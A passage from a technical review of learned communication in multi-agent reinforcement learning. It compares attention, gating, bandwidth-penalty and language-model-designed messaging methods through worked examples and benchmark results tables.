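| Coloured squares, all seek red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 | not reported |
| Coloured squares, different colours | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 | not reported |
| Traffic junctions, hard | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 97.1 |
| Fireplace | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 | not reported |

When all four agents look for the same colour, a message that helps one agent helps them all, and the learned weights add nothing. The weights add 3.4 points when the agents have different goals and 5.7 points in the traffic game. If the runs are independent, the standard errors of these two gains are about 3.3 and 4.7 points, so each gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. The second round of messages adds 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6. TarMAC's results are therefore good evidence that messages help and that a second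 exchange helps, but weaker evidence that learned weights are better than a plain average.

### How weights thin out in a large team

Softmax computes each weight relative to all the others, so the number of teammates affects it. Suppose one relevant teammate has a score of 2 and all the others have 0. With three teammates, the relevant one gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+2}=\frac{7.39}{9.39}=0.79.$$

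With 20 teammates, the same score gives $7.39/26.39=0.28$, and the 19 irrelevant teammates share the remaining 0.72.

For example, suppose each teammate sends B one number, either +1 or −1. A's number indicates whether the food is on the right or the left, and the other numbers are random. With three teammates, A contributes 0.79 to B's weighted sum in the correct direction, and the other two can shift the sum by at most 0.21, so its sign is always correct. With 20 teammates, A contributes only 0.28, and the sum has the wrong sign in about 3 per cent of cases. Multiplying the sum by a constant does not help, because it enlarges the noise too.

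Training can make up for this by raising the relevant teammate's score. To keep a weight of 0.79 among 20 teammates, the score must rise from 2 to 4.25. The required score grows only with the logarithm of the team's size, so dilution is a mild problem for a team that trains and acts at the same size, but a team that trains with few agents and then acts with many has no chance to adjust its scores.

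### Why separate gates can close when softmax weights cannot

Softmax weights add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores. If three teammates all have a score of −10, each gets a weight of one third, the same as if all three scores were 0. An agent with nothing to learn from its teammates therefore still receives their messages with a total weight of 1.

TarMAC gets around this by letting agents attend to their own message. If an agent gives itself a score of 5 and its teammates 0, three teammates together get a weight of 0.02. Das and colleagues found that this improved performance, especially when an agent had reached its goal and only needed to stay there. An empty message that every agent can attend to would have the same effect. Either way, the teammates' combined weight grows with the size of the team. At the same scores, it reaches 0.12 with 20 teammates and 0.46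 with 127.

A sigmoid gate for each teammate avoids the constraint, because each gate depends only on its own score. All the gates can be nearly closed at once, since a gate with a score of −5 lets through 0.7 per cent of a message. Opening one gate also doesn't reduce what another lets through. If two of 20 teammates are relevant and both have a score of 2, sigmoid gates let through 88 per cent of each of their messages, while softmax gives each a weight of 0.23.

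Separate gates have their own drawback, because the sum of the messages grows with the number of open gates. Twenty half-open gates let through as much as ten full messages, and a network trained with three teammates received no inputs that large during training. Softmax keeps the sum in the same range for any team size.

Two other parts of the network can do some of the filtering. A sender with nothing to report can learn to send a value vector of zeros, which adds nothing to a receiver's weighted sum whatever its weight, but every teammate then receives the same zeros. The receiver's own network can also learn to ignore the weighted sum in some situations.

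### Choosing teammates first and weighting them second

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to solve the problem in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* by cutting off irrelevant teammates completely. Their mechanism, G2ANet, has two stages.

In the hard stage, the network makes a yes-or-no choice about each teammate. It pairs the agent's encoding with each teammate's and feeds the pairs one after another into a recurrent network that reads the list in both directions, so the choice about one teammate can depend on all the others. A yes-or-no choice has no slope for training to follow. G2ANet therefore uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores of "yes" and "no" and then applies a smooth function whose output is close to 0 or 1. The soft stage computes ordinary attention weights for the teammates. The agent then receives

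$$x_i=\sum_{j\neq i}W_h^{ij}\,W_s^{ij}\,h_j,\qquad W_s^{ij}\propto\exp\!\big(s_{ij}\,W_h^{ij}\big),$$

where $W_h^{ij}$ is the hard choice (0 or 1), $W_s^{ij}$ the soft weight, $s_{ij}$ the match between query and key, and $h_j$ teammate $j$'s encoding.

By these formulas, a teammate that the hard stage cuts still counts in the softmax, because its score becomes 0 and $\exp(0)=1$. If the hard stage keeps one teammate with a score of 2 and cuts the other 19, the one it keeps gets a weight of only 0.28. The other 19 drop out later, when the formula for $x_i$ multiplies their weights by 0. G2ANet removes the noise from irrelevant teammates, and the sign in the example with +1 and −1 would always be correct, but the useful message still shrinks as the team grows. Leaving the cut teammates out of the softmax would have given the remaining one a weight of 1.

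Because G2ANet multiplies rejected teammates' contributions by 0, $x_i$ is 0 when the hard stage cuts everyone, so an agent can ignore its whole team without attending to itself. But the hard stage needs every teammate's encoding before it can reject any of them, so it reduces how much the actor has to process but not how much the team has to send.

Liu, Wang and colleagues limited each car in the traffic game to observing its own position. The table gives average success rates in per cent over ten runs. CommNet averages all messages. In IC3Net, each agent decides whether to send a message, and receivers average the messages that arrive.

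| Cars | CommNet | IC3Net | With G2ANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 99.7 |
| 10 | 78.8 | 90.8 | 97.6 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 70.9 | 82.3 |

G2ANet's lead over IC3Net grew from about 6 points with five cars to 11 with 20. The comparison included no method with soft attention alone, such as TarMAC, so it doesn't show how much the hard stage contributed. A second experiment gives better evidence of that, though it used G2ANet in the critic. Five predators chased two prey, and G2ANet ended with a higher average reward than MAAC, which uses only soft weights. G2ANet learned more slowly at first, which Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute to its more complex network.

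### MASIA's shared summary of the team's observations

TarMAC and G2ANet learn their messages and weights from rewards alone. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Efficient Multi-agent Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* that rewards are too weak a signal for this, particularly in complex tasks. Their method, MASIA, gives the filter extra training targets.

In MASIA, every agent sends its raw observation to all the others, as in full sharing. The learning happens at the receiving end:

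1. An encoder applies attention to all the observations and condenses the result into one list of numbers, $z$. All agents use the same encoder, so they all arrive at the same $z$.
2. A focusing network gives each agent its own list of sigmoid gates, $w_i$, with one gate for each number in $z$.
3. The agent multiplies $z$ by its gates and chooses an action from the product and its own observation.

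The gates apply to parts of the summary, so an agent can block some aspect of the situation but not a particular teammate. Because the gates are sigmoids, they can all close at once.

MASIA trains the encoder with three losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared error of a decoder that recovers the simulator's true state $s$ from the summary:

$$L_{\text{ae}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z^t)-s^t\rVert^2 .$$

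The prediction loss trains a second network to work out future summaries from the present summary and the team's actions:

$$L_{m}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat z^{\,t+k}-\tilde z^{\,t+k}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z^{\,t+k}$ is the prediction for $k$ steps ahead and $\tilde z^{\,t+k}$ is the summary that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the real observations at that time. The third loss is the ordinary error in the predicted return, which also trains the focusing network.

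Guan and colleagues intend the reconstruction loss to make the summary sufficient and the prediction loss to make it compact, but neither loss favours useful information by itself. The reconstruction loss treats all parts of the state alike, as LIAM's does. An encoder that produced the same $z$ in every situation would predict its own future outputs perfectly, and only the other two losses discourage this. The focusing gates, which learn from rewards, are the part of MASIA that can separate useful information from the rest.

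### MASIA's results in foraging and elsewhere

Guan and colleagues compared MASIA with three other methods: QMIX, whose agents send no messages; TarMAC; and full sharing, where each agent receives all the observations without MASIA's encoder and gates. Two of the tasks were foraging games in which agents see only one square away. One had six agents and four food items on an 11x11 grid, and the other had ten agents and six food items on a 20x20 grid.

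The paper reports that MASIA performed best on all benchmarks, but its discussion of foraging describes the result as comparable to QMIX and TarMAC. After 2 million training steps, MASIA's agents did about as well in foraging as QMIX's agents, which shared nothing. Guan and colleagues explain QMIX's good result by saying that agents can see the squares near them. Even perfect sharing also can't reveal food that no agent sees. Each agent sees 3 by 3 squares, so six agents together see at most 45 per cent of the smaller grid, and ten agents see at most 23 per cent of the larger one.

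In *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, an extended version of the paper, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the same methods on fixed recordings of earlier play. This removes the problem of exploration, because the recordings already contain successful loads. The table gives the results in per cent for recordings of well-trained teams. In Hallway, agents start at random distances from a goal and must reach it at the same moment. In the StarCraft map, one flying observer must find the enemy for ten other units.

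| Task | No messages | Full sharing | TarMAC | MASIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, one group | 0.3 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| StarCraft, one observer | 9.3 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 84.1 |
| Foraging, 11x11 | 82.9 | 76.5 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Foraging, 20x20 | 44.9 | 42.9 | 52.5 | 54.7 |
| Traffic junction, medium | 87.9 | 15.8 | 75.5 | 88.6 |

Messages are essential in Hallway and on the StarCraft map, where full sharing, TarMAC and MASIA all did far better than the team without messages. In the traffic game, MASIA only matched the team without messages, and full sharing did far worse.

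Foraging lies in between. The margins of error for these four methods are 10 to 16 points, too wide to rely on any single comparison. But Guan and colleagues repeated the test on five kinds of recordings for each grid, from expert play to poor play. Compared with the team without messages, MASIA scored higher in all ten tests, by 7 points on average, and TarMAC scored higher in nine, by an average of 6 points. Full sharing scored lower in all ten, by 4 points on average. The ten tests are not independent because they use only two games, but they are the best evidence here that a filter turns the small drop from sharing observations in foraging into a small gain. They also show that MASIA's additional training losses improved little on TarMAC's plain attention.

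Guan and colleagues tested the two extra losses in Hallway. Removing either one slowed learning, and with both removed, some runs failed to solve the harder version, in which separate groups must arrive at different times. Full sharing also solves Hallway, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the lack of redundancy in its observations. Hallway is therefore a weak test of whether the losses help agents ignore useless information.

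### Training messages to predict what an agent will see next

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, also add a training target. Their method, MARC, uses attention to build each message, which consists of ten numbers. A recurrent network then predicts an agent's next observation from its earlier observations and the earlier messages, and the prediction error becomes part of the loss. The idea is that messages that help with this prediction contain useful information.

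Pina and colleagues justify this with a theorem that knowing the previous messages, in addition to its own previous observations, cannot increase an agent's uncertainty about its next observation. The theorem is correct, but it holds for any message, including random noise, which leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so it does not show that the messages will be useful.

The target also favours messages about what is about to come into view, such as a teammate around the corner, because MARC predicts one step ahead. Food eight squares away cannot appear in the next observation, so this loss gives the agents no reason to mention it. In the warehouse, the same loss would reward messages about nearby robots more than messages about a distant requested shelf.

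MARC was better than TarMAC and MASIA in most of the experiments. In one game, four agents had to catch two prey on a 7x7 grid. Each catch took at least two agents, and trying alone was penalized. When the penalty was low, TarMAC and MASIA achieved positive rewards. With the two higher penalties, only MARC and CommNet succeeded. CommNet just averages the messages, so attention cannot explain the success. The game closest to level-based foraging was Lumberjacks, where four agents cut down 12 trees and each needed between one and four agents at once. MARC clearly beat the other methods in that game.

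Pina and colleagues plotted the messages of two agents in a StarCraft battle to show what the extra loss does. The numbers in the messages lay between about −4 and 4 with the loss, and between about −10 and 10 without it. They interpret the narrower range, and the lower differential entropy that goes with it, as a sign of clearer messages. But multiplying every number by 0.4 would also narrow the range and lower the entropy, and the receiver could undo this scaling without losing any information. The comparison of returns is better evidence for MARC than this analysis of its messages.

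### Actors that attend to every observation

Some methods replace separate messages with one network that processes all the agents' observations whenever the team acts. TAAC, the method in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, does this in its actor as well as its critic. The actor encodes each agent's observation, applies attention across the team, and computes each agent's action probabilities from the result.

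TAAC's actor has no direct path from an agent's own observation to its action, which is meant to make agents rely on the attention. An agent's own observation can therefore be diluted just as its teammates' can. With equal scores, it makes up one third of what the agent acts on in a team of three, and would make up one twentieth in a team of 20. TAAC also adds a loss that penalises agents whose attention outputs are too similar, to encourage them to take on different roles.

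The experiments used simulated football with three players a side. Each algorithm trained for seven days, and then 20 teams played 5,000 games. TAAC won most often. PPO, whose players learn and act without shared information, was close behind. MAAC did poorly, but it never reached the training stages with a real opponent, so its result is weak evidence against it. The comparison with PPO is fairer, but TAAC differs from PPO in its actor, critic and additional loss, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the three.

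The same paper describes the Multi-Agent Transformer, in which agents choose one after another and each can take the earlier choices into account. This would help two fully informed warehouse robots that might otherwise set off for the same shelf, because the second could pick a different one. TAAC's designers object that learning to choose in turn may lead to different solutions from those of a game in which everyone chooses at once. The objection is weaker for a cooperative team that can share its choices before anyone moves.

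Papadopoulos and colleagues tested MAT-DEC, the version whose agents do not communicate, in the warehouse. Its scores there measure what the transformer does for agents that act alone, not what attention over the whole team's observations would add.

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) uses attention between agents to add to what each one knows before it chooses an action. Gupta and colleagues report that SACHI matched or beat the best of twelve other methods on each of five tasks, and that versions of equal size did better the more their weights depended on the content of the messages. SACHI computes each agent's action values from the encodings of all agents' current observations, so agents have to share those observations or their encodings at every step, although Gupta and colleagues describe its execution as decentralised, with no explicit communication.

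### Building distance into the weights

Weights based on content alone may not be enough in a crowd. Mu, Wu and An (2026), in *SPARC*, study robots that have to reach individual goals on a grid without colliding, and argue that attention in existing methods spreads over distant robots when it should focus on nearby ones. They add the distance between two robots to the attention score:

$$s_{ij}=q_{ij}^\top k_{ij},\qquad q_{ij}=W_q(o_i+d_{i\to j}),\qquad k_{ij}=W_k(o_j+d_{j\to i}),$$

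where $q_{ij}$ is the query, $k_{ij}$ is the key, $o_i$ is robot $i$'s encoded observation and $d_{i\to j}$ is a learned list of numbers that represents the distance in grid steps. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. One compares the robots' observations, as in ordinary attention. Two combine an observation with the distance, and the fourth depends on distance alone. Through that last term, training can lower the score of every faraway robot, whatever it observes.

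SPARC also gives a weight of exactly 0 to robots beyond a set radius, listed as 40 squares, but its grids are at most 40 squares wide. If robots stood at random on the largest grid, this cutoff would exclude only about one pair in 40, so the learned distance term must account for nearly all of the effect of distance on the weights.

Mu and colleagues trained the method with eight robots and tested it with up to 128 on a 40x40 grid. A test run succeeded only if every robot reached its goal within 256 steps. The table shows approximate success rates for 128 robots when obstacles cover 30 per cent of the squares.

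| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No messages | 40% |
| Attention based on content | 50% |
| Attention based on content and distance | 75% |

Dilution should do the most harm here. A teammate with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.55 among seven teammates but 0.06 among 127, and the networks had no training at the larger size. But the robots' surroundings were familiar. With 30 per cent obstacles, 128 robots on the large grid have 8.75 free squares each, the same as eight robots on the 10x10 grids that were among the training grids. The large number of distant teammates was new, and a distance term lets each robot discount them. The result fits this explanation well, although Mu and colleagues did not report the weights. They ran at least 100 test episodes per setting, which reduces the role of luck in testing but not in training.

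Some of the maps imitate warehouses, with shelves and narrow aisles, but the task is simpler than RWARE because each robot knows its goal from the start. Papoudakis and colleagues thought that robots blocking aisles were the main difficulty for teams of four in RWARE, and distance is a good guide to which robots might do that. But a robot that has just passed a requested shelf may be at the other end of the building, so distance is a poor guide to which robot that is.

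## Gates that decide when, with whom and how much to share

TarMAC's attention and MASIA's gates let an agent ignore messages only after its teammates have sent them, which is wasteful when radio bandwidth is scarce. Other methods let agents choose whether to send a message, whom to send it to, or how much to include.

### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks training

Suppose A's network computes a score, and A tells B which side the food is on only if the score is above 0. If the score rises from −0.3 to −0.2, A still stays silent, B still guesses, and the average return stays at 0.5. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a tiny change in it would change the return. Here that effect is zero at every score except 0, where the return jumps and has no slope. Training therefore never opens the gate, although the message would double the return.

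A gate between 0 and 1 does have a slope, but with a gate of 0.1 A still has to transmit the message, only scaled down. G2ANet uses a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no choice. Of three methods from 2018 to 2020 that took other approaches instead, IC3Net learns its gate by trial and error, while ATOC and I2C train theirs to predict a label.

### IC3Net learns its gate from rewards

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, made the gate an extra action. A small network $f$ takes agent $j$'s memory $h_j$ and outputs probabilities for "send" and "don't send", from which the agent draws its choice $g_j$. Each agent then receives the average of what the others sent:

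$$g_j^{t+1}=f(h_j^t),\qquad c_j^{t+1}=\frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{k\neq j} g_k^{t+1}\,h_k^{t+1},$$

where $J$ is the number of agents and $C$ a learned matrix.

The gate is trained with REINFORCE, which makes a choice more probable when the return that followed was better than usual, so it needs no gradient through the gate. In the food example, suppose A sends half the time and B follows what it hears. Sending yields 1 and silence yields 0.5 on average. The overall average is 0.75, so training makes sending more probable. If B has not yet learned to follow the message, both choices yield 0.5 on average and the gate has nothing to learn from. The training signal is also noisy, because B guesses right on half of the silent tries.

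An agent sets its gate for step $t+1$ from its memory at step $t$, before it knows what it will have to report. A warehouse robot that finds a requested shelf has therefore already decided whether to send a message at that step. The average of incoming messages divides by $J-1$, where $J$ is the number of agents, regardless of how many agents send. With 20 agents, one useful message is therefore scaled down to 1/19 of its size even if the other 18 possible senders are silent.

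In the main test of the gate, predators on a 5x5 grid searched for a stationary prey. The prey was also a learning agent, and it learned to stay silent because it earned a reward for each step until a predator reached it. Predators that competed for the reward rarely sent messages and stopped sending them once they reached the prey, while cooperating predators kept their gates close to 1.

IC3Net's gate is a weak filter for teams because it tends to stay open in cooperative tasks. Sending a message carries no penalty and rarely hurts, so closing the gate seldom increases the reward. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate at 1 (open) in these tasks to speed up training. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) also found that the gate stayed effectively open in its cooperative games. IC3Net's lead over CommNet in the traffic game therefore probably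 comes more from its individual rewards than from its gate. Singh and colleagues found that individual rewards led to faster and better learning than a shared one. *When to Communicate* (2026) describes IC3Net's gate as a black box that does not explicitly represent uncertainty, and proposes a gate based on the agents' beliefs instead.

### ATOC and I2C learn their gates from labels

*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) introduces ATOC, whose gate is a classifier. The classifier takes a list of 128 numbers that encodes an agent's observation and intended action, and outputs the probability that the agent should start a communication group. Every 15 steps, each agent decides whether to start a group. An agent that starts one picks a limited number of the agents it can see, preferring the nearest. A recurrent network then processes the group's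 encodings in sequence, forward and backward, and gives each member a revised encoding to use in choosing its action.

The label is the average gain in estimated value across the group $G_i$:

$$\Delta Q_i=\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{j\in G_i}\big[Q(o_j,a_j)-Q(o_j,\bar a_j)\big],$$

where $a_j$ is the action that agent $j$ takes after communicating and $\bar a_j$ the one it would take alone. At the end of each episode, ATOC rescales the gains so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and the gate learns to predict the rescaled gain from the agent's encoding.

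In the main experiment, 50 agents had to spread out over 50 landmarks without colliding, and each saw only its three nearest neighbours and four landmarks. ATOC reached a higher average reward than the same algorithm without communication, and than CommNet and BiCNet, in which all agents communicate all the time.

The label has two faults. First, rescaling removes the difference between help and harm. If the gains in an episode are −0.4, −0.1 and 0, the labels are 0, 0.75 and 1, and the gate learns to open in situations where communication never helped. Second, the critic receives only agent $j$'s own observation. In the food example, the input to B's critic doesn't include the food's side, so the critic gives "left" and "right" equal values, and $\Delta Q$ is 0 for a message worth 0.5. ATOC's label can reward agents for coordinating their actions, but it misses the value of facts that the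 receiver lacks. ATOC's rule of contacting only visible agents makes this worse, because agents that see each other in foraging or the warehouse also see much of the same area.

*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) introduced I2C, in which an agent chooses its partners one by one. The input to the gate is the agent's own observation and a teammate's identity, and the output is whether to communicate with that teammate. The label is the effect that teammate $j$'s action has on agent $i$'s choice:

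$$\mathcal I_i^j=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(a_i\mid a_{-i},o)\,\big\|\,P(a_i\mid a_{-ij},o)\big).$$

Both distributions come from the centralised critic. The first accounts for every teammate's action, and the second leaves out $j$'s. The KL divergence between them is 0 if leaving out $j$'s action makes no difference. I2C uses the same measure to cut messages that barely change the receiver's choice, and its experiments test how much this reduces communication.

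The label is based on a teammate's action, but the receiver often needs the teammate's observation. During training, the critic has access to the food's side. If it also predicts that A will go there, it can rate B's two moves almost as well without A's move as input, so the label is close to 0 even though B needs A's reading. During execution, the gate also has only the receiver's observation as input. A warehouse robot cannot tell from the nine squares it observes which distant robot has just passed a requested shelf.

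### A price on what messages contain

If messages are free, a cooperative team has little reason to send fewer. A designer can change that by subtracting a price from the reward. One version is the information bottleneck, which Rundong Wang and colleagues applied to agents' messages in 2020, in a paper that Canesse and colleagues cite as an information-theoretic approach to limited bandwidth. Its general form is

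$$\max\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]-\lambda\, I(M;O),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price and $I(M;O)$ is the mutual information between a sender's message and its observation, the number of bits that the message reveals about what the sender saw.

Suppose A's ten yes-or-no readings are independent and equally uncertain. Sending all ten incurs a penalty of $10\lambda$, while sending only the food's side incurs $\lambda$, and both give B a return of 1. For any positive $\lambda$, A therefore does better to send only the useful bit. If $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, the amount that bit adds to B's return, A does best to send nothing.

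Mutual information is hard to compute, so training usually replaces it with an upper bound. The sender's network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the message and draws the number from that normal distribution. It then pays

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big),$$

the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. If A signals "left" with a mean of −2 and "right" with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, B can read the side from the sign about 98 per cent of the time. The penalty is 2, which equals 2.9 bits, for a message that reveals at most one. The bound can thus make a useful message look too expensive.

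The penalty for sending messages can also cause problems early in training. Until B has learned to use A's messages, they incur the penalty without increasing the reward, so A may learn to stop sending them before B can learn to use them. Starting the penalty at zero and raising it later avoids this.

### The worth of one message among several

A team that can afford only a few messages needs to know what each one contributes. The measure that Amoh and colleagues proposed compares a single message with none. It scores 0 for each of two readings that reveal the food's side only in combination, and gives full marks to both of two identical reports. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, handles both cases. For a set $K$ of $k$ messages, the value of message $i$ is

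$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the return the receiver can expect with only the messages in $S$. It is the average gain from adding message $i$ if the messages arrive in random order.

With the two readings that work only in combination, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each is worth 0.25 when averaged over the two orders of arrival. With two identical reports, the first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each is again worth 0.25. The values always add up to the joint gain, but a selector can't use them alone to decide which messages to keep, because it should keep both readings but only one of the identical reports.

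SMS, a method from 2022, uses Shapley values to score messages. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every subset of messages, which is 8 subsets for 3 messages and 524,288 for 19. It also requires a critic that can evaluate situations with messages missing. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) tested SMS in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where it did far worse than a team that sent no messages.

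### HiComm asks for one entry from one teammate

Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, let the receiver ask for what it needs. The method requires observations with a structure of groups and entities, such as subnets that contain computers. At each step:

1. The receiver turns its own observation, and a record of which entries it can see, into a query.
2. It compares the query with one learned key per group and picks a group.
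3. It picks a teammate to ask about that group.
4. The teammate compares the query with the entities it can see in the group, picks one, and sends back that entity's features unchanged, along with its address.

Each pick uses the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax. The agents act on the hard choice, but the backward pass substitutes the smooth one. This gives the gates a usable but slightly inaccurate gradient.

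An additional loss steers the three picks towards entries whose values are higher in the teammate's observation than in the receiver's. This favours information that is new to the receiver, whether or not it is useful, so in the food example the lamp would count as much as the food's side. The loss fades out during training, and then only the team's reward guides the picks.

Zhao and colleagues compared HiComm with no sharing, full sharing, and two learned methods, CACOM and T2MAC. In CACOM, senders broadcast a short summary and then tailor a message to each receiver. In T2MAC, senders contact selected teammates, and receivers weigh each message by how informative it seems. The tasks were attacking a simulated company network, five-a-side battles in SMACv2 (a StarCraft benchmark with random units and starting positions), and a football counterattack. The table gives the team's reward, with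 the kilobytes each agent received per episode in brackets.

| Task and algorithm | No sharing | Full sharing | CACOM | T2MAC | HiComm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, IPPO | 1,436 | 1,763 (8,421) | 1,517 (41) | 1,623 (144) | 1,527 (8) |
| Network, MAPPO | 990 | 2,110 (8,421) | 1,692 (37) | 1,554 (134) | 1,941 (8) |
| StarCraft, Protoss units, MAPPO | 14.8 | 17.4 (244) | 16.0 (47) | 15.6 (169) | 16.7 (11) |
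| Football, MAPPO | 0.79 | 0.89 (382) | 0.83 (21) | 0.85 (137) | 0.86 (14) |

HiComm earned a higher reward than both other learned methods in nine of ten combinations of task and algorithm, all but the first row of the results table. Full sharing earned the highest reward in all ten, so in these tests the filter saved bandwidth but lost some performance. In the network task with MAPPO, HiComm recovered 85 per cent of the gap between no sharing and full sharing, but that gap is large partly because MAPPO did so badly without messages. The table gives no margins of error, which matters most for football, where the learned methods are within 0.03 of each other.

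The savings are probably smaller than reported, because the count seems to omit the query that the receiver sends to its teammate. In football, a reply consists of seven features and a two-number address. At four bytes per number over 400 steps, the replies alone come to 14 kilobytes, which is the entire reported total.

Zhao and colleagues did not test foraging or the warehouse. Foraging observations have a suitable structure, with food items in one group and agents in another, but sending an entry unchanged would cause the problem with relative coordinates that Santos and colleagues found. In the warehouse, a reply about a requested shelf would likewise lack the position of the robot that sees the shelf, because that position is a separate entry.

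### Learning how precisely to speak

Messages usually consist of 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise than most situations require. *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends DDCL, a method that trains agents to send fewer bits.

The sender adds a small random number $\epsilon$ to its value $z$, rounds the sum to a grid with steps of width $\delta$, and sends the grid position as a whole number. The receiver converts the position back and subtracts the same $\epsilon$, which it can generate because the two agents' random number generators are synchronized. The result is $z$ plus noise that does not depend on $z$. If the sender raises $z$ by 0.1, the receiver's value rises by 0.1 on average, so the gradient passes through the rounding step without bias.

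Small whole numbers need few bits, and the sender transmits nothing for 0. Training therefore adds a cost for each number in the message,

$$\log_2\!\Big(\frac{2|z|}{\delta}+1\Big),$$

which is an upper bound on its expected length in bits. A value of 0 costs nothing, one of $0.5\delta$ costs 1 bit, and one of $3.5\delta$ costs 3 bits. With this cost, an agent can learn to shorten a message gradually until it sends none, so a yes-or-no gate becomes the extreme case of low precision.

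In a small test, a speaker told a listener which of six squares on an 8x8 grid was the goal. The speaker learned to use 0.25 bits for the most frequent goal, which came up in 51.5 per cent of episodes, and 16 bits for the rarest. Its code averaged 4.75 bits. Kapoor and colleagues compare it with a fixed 6-bit code for all 64 squares, but numbering the six goals would take only 3 bits, and the theoretical minimum is 1.81. The speaker learned to make frequent messages short, but its code was inefficient. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this partly to the rare goals, which the speaker met too seldom to learn short messages for.

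Kapoor and colleagues added DDCL to IC3Net, TarMAC, GA-Comm and MAGIC in predator-prey, traffic and football games, with five runs each. Bandwidth fell by a factor of between 10 and 100,000, and success rates often stayed the same or rose. The gains in success are less certain than the reductions in bandwidth, because many of the hardest tasks had wide confidence intervals. The largest gain, 467 per cent for IC3Net in football, is relative to a version that had learned the task poorly. A plain transformer trained with MAPPO and DDCL had one of the best trade-offs between success and bandwidth in nearly every game, which suggests that penalising each bit sent may matter more than specialised gates.

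### Small messages without a small memory

In CommNet and IC3Net, an agent's message is its memory, so limiting messages to four numbers also limits memory to four numbers, which makes the agent worse at choosing its own actions. Canesse and colleagues argue that much of the damage done by bandwidth limits comes from this combination of shorter messages and smaller memory. Their method, SLIM, encodes the observation once for the agent's own policy and then compresses a copy into a message, so the policy keeps its full 128 numbers however short the message is. TarMAC also separates the message from the policy's memory, but its messages arrive one step late, while SLIM's agents exchange messages before acting. SLIM's agents can also store all past messages and apply attention to them.

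To compare methods fairly, Canesse and colleagues define a budget $\beta$ with

$$\sigma\times k\times d\le\beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of the team that each agent sends to, $k$ the number of rounds per step and $d$ the length of a message. One round of TarMAC's messages, with 48 numbers to everyone, needs a budget of 48, and two rounds need 96. The table shows the results at $\beta=64$, averaged over four runs. CommFormer is a transformer that can learn which agents should be connected.

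| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, medium (steps, lower is better) | 24.8 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Traffic junction, easy (% success) | 31.2 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99.3 |
| Traffic junction, medium (% success) | 77.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |

When Canesse and colleagues lowered the budget to 1, SLIM did slightly worse in the traffic game and lost little elsewhere, while most of the other methods got much worse. The effect is plausible, but the comparison favours SLIM somewhat, because the researchers tuned its training settings on these tasks and mostly kept the published settings for the other methods. CommNet scored 31 per cent on the easy traffic game but 77 per cent on the medium one, which suggests that some of those settings did not suit the tasks.

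A budget of 1 is also less strict than it sounds, because it allows one 32-bit number per step, which can hold all ten of A's yes-or-no readings or a car's position on a grid. The budget doesn't account for delays and lost messages, which are a separate problem for teams that rely on messages.

### Ten methods under one set-up

In LMAC, Bae and colleagues use a large language model to choose what agents send. Given a description of the task and of every feature, the model writes a program that turns observations into messages, then revises it twice. For each revision, a network tries to reconstruct the true state from an agent's history and messages, and the language model receives a summary of which parts of the state each agent fails to recover. The program then stays fixed while QMIX trains the agents to use its messages.

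On one StarCraft map, a flying observer had to guide ten ground units to an enemy. The first program sent the enemy's position relative to the observer, which the ground units could not use without knowing where the observer was. The same problem arises in foraging with relative coordinates. The language model's first revision added clues to the observer's position, and its second added a common reference point and the identities of the teammates in view. Across four maps, the average win rate was 68.5 per cent with the first program, 77.8 after one revision and 82.9 after two. A learned filter could not have fixed the problem, because the missing fact was not in any single observation.

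Bae and colleagues also trained LMAC and other methods on SMACv2 for 3 million steps, with five runs each. The table gives average win rates in per cent for three kinds of units. In MAIC, agents send messages designed to influence the action values of particular teammates. "True state" is QMIX with the whole state as input, even while the agents act.

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
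| QMIX, no messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Full sharing | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| TarMAC | 29.7 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| SMS (Shapley values) | 34.0 | 27.0 | 13.5 |
| MASIA | 54.7 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| T2MAC | 61.7 | 48.2 | 35.1 |
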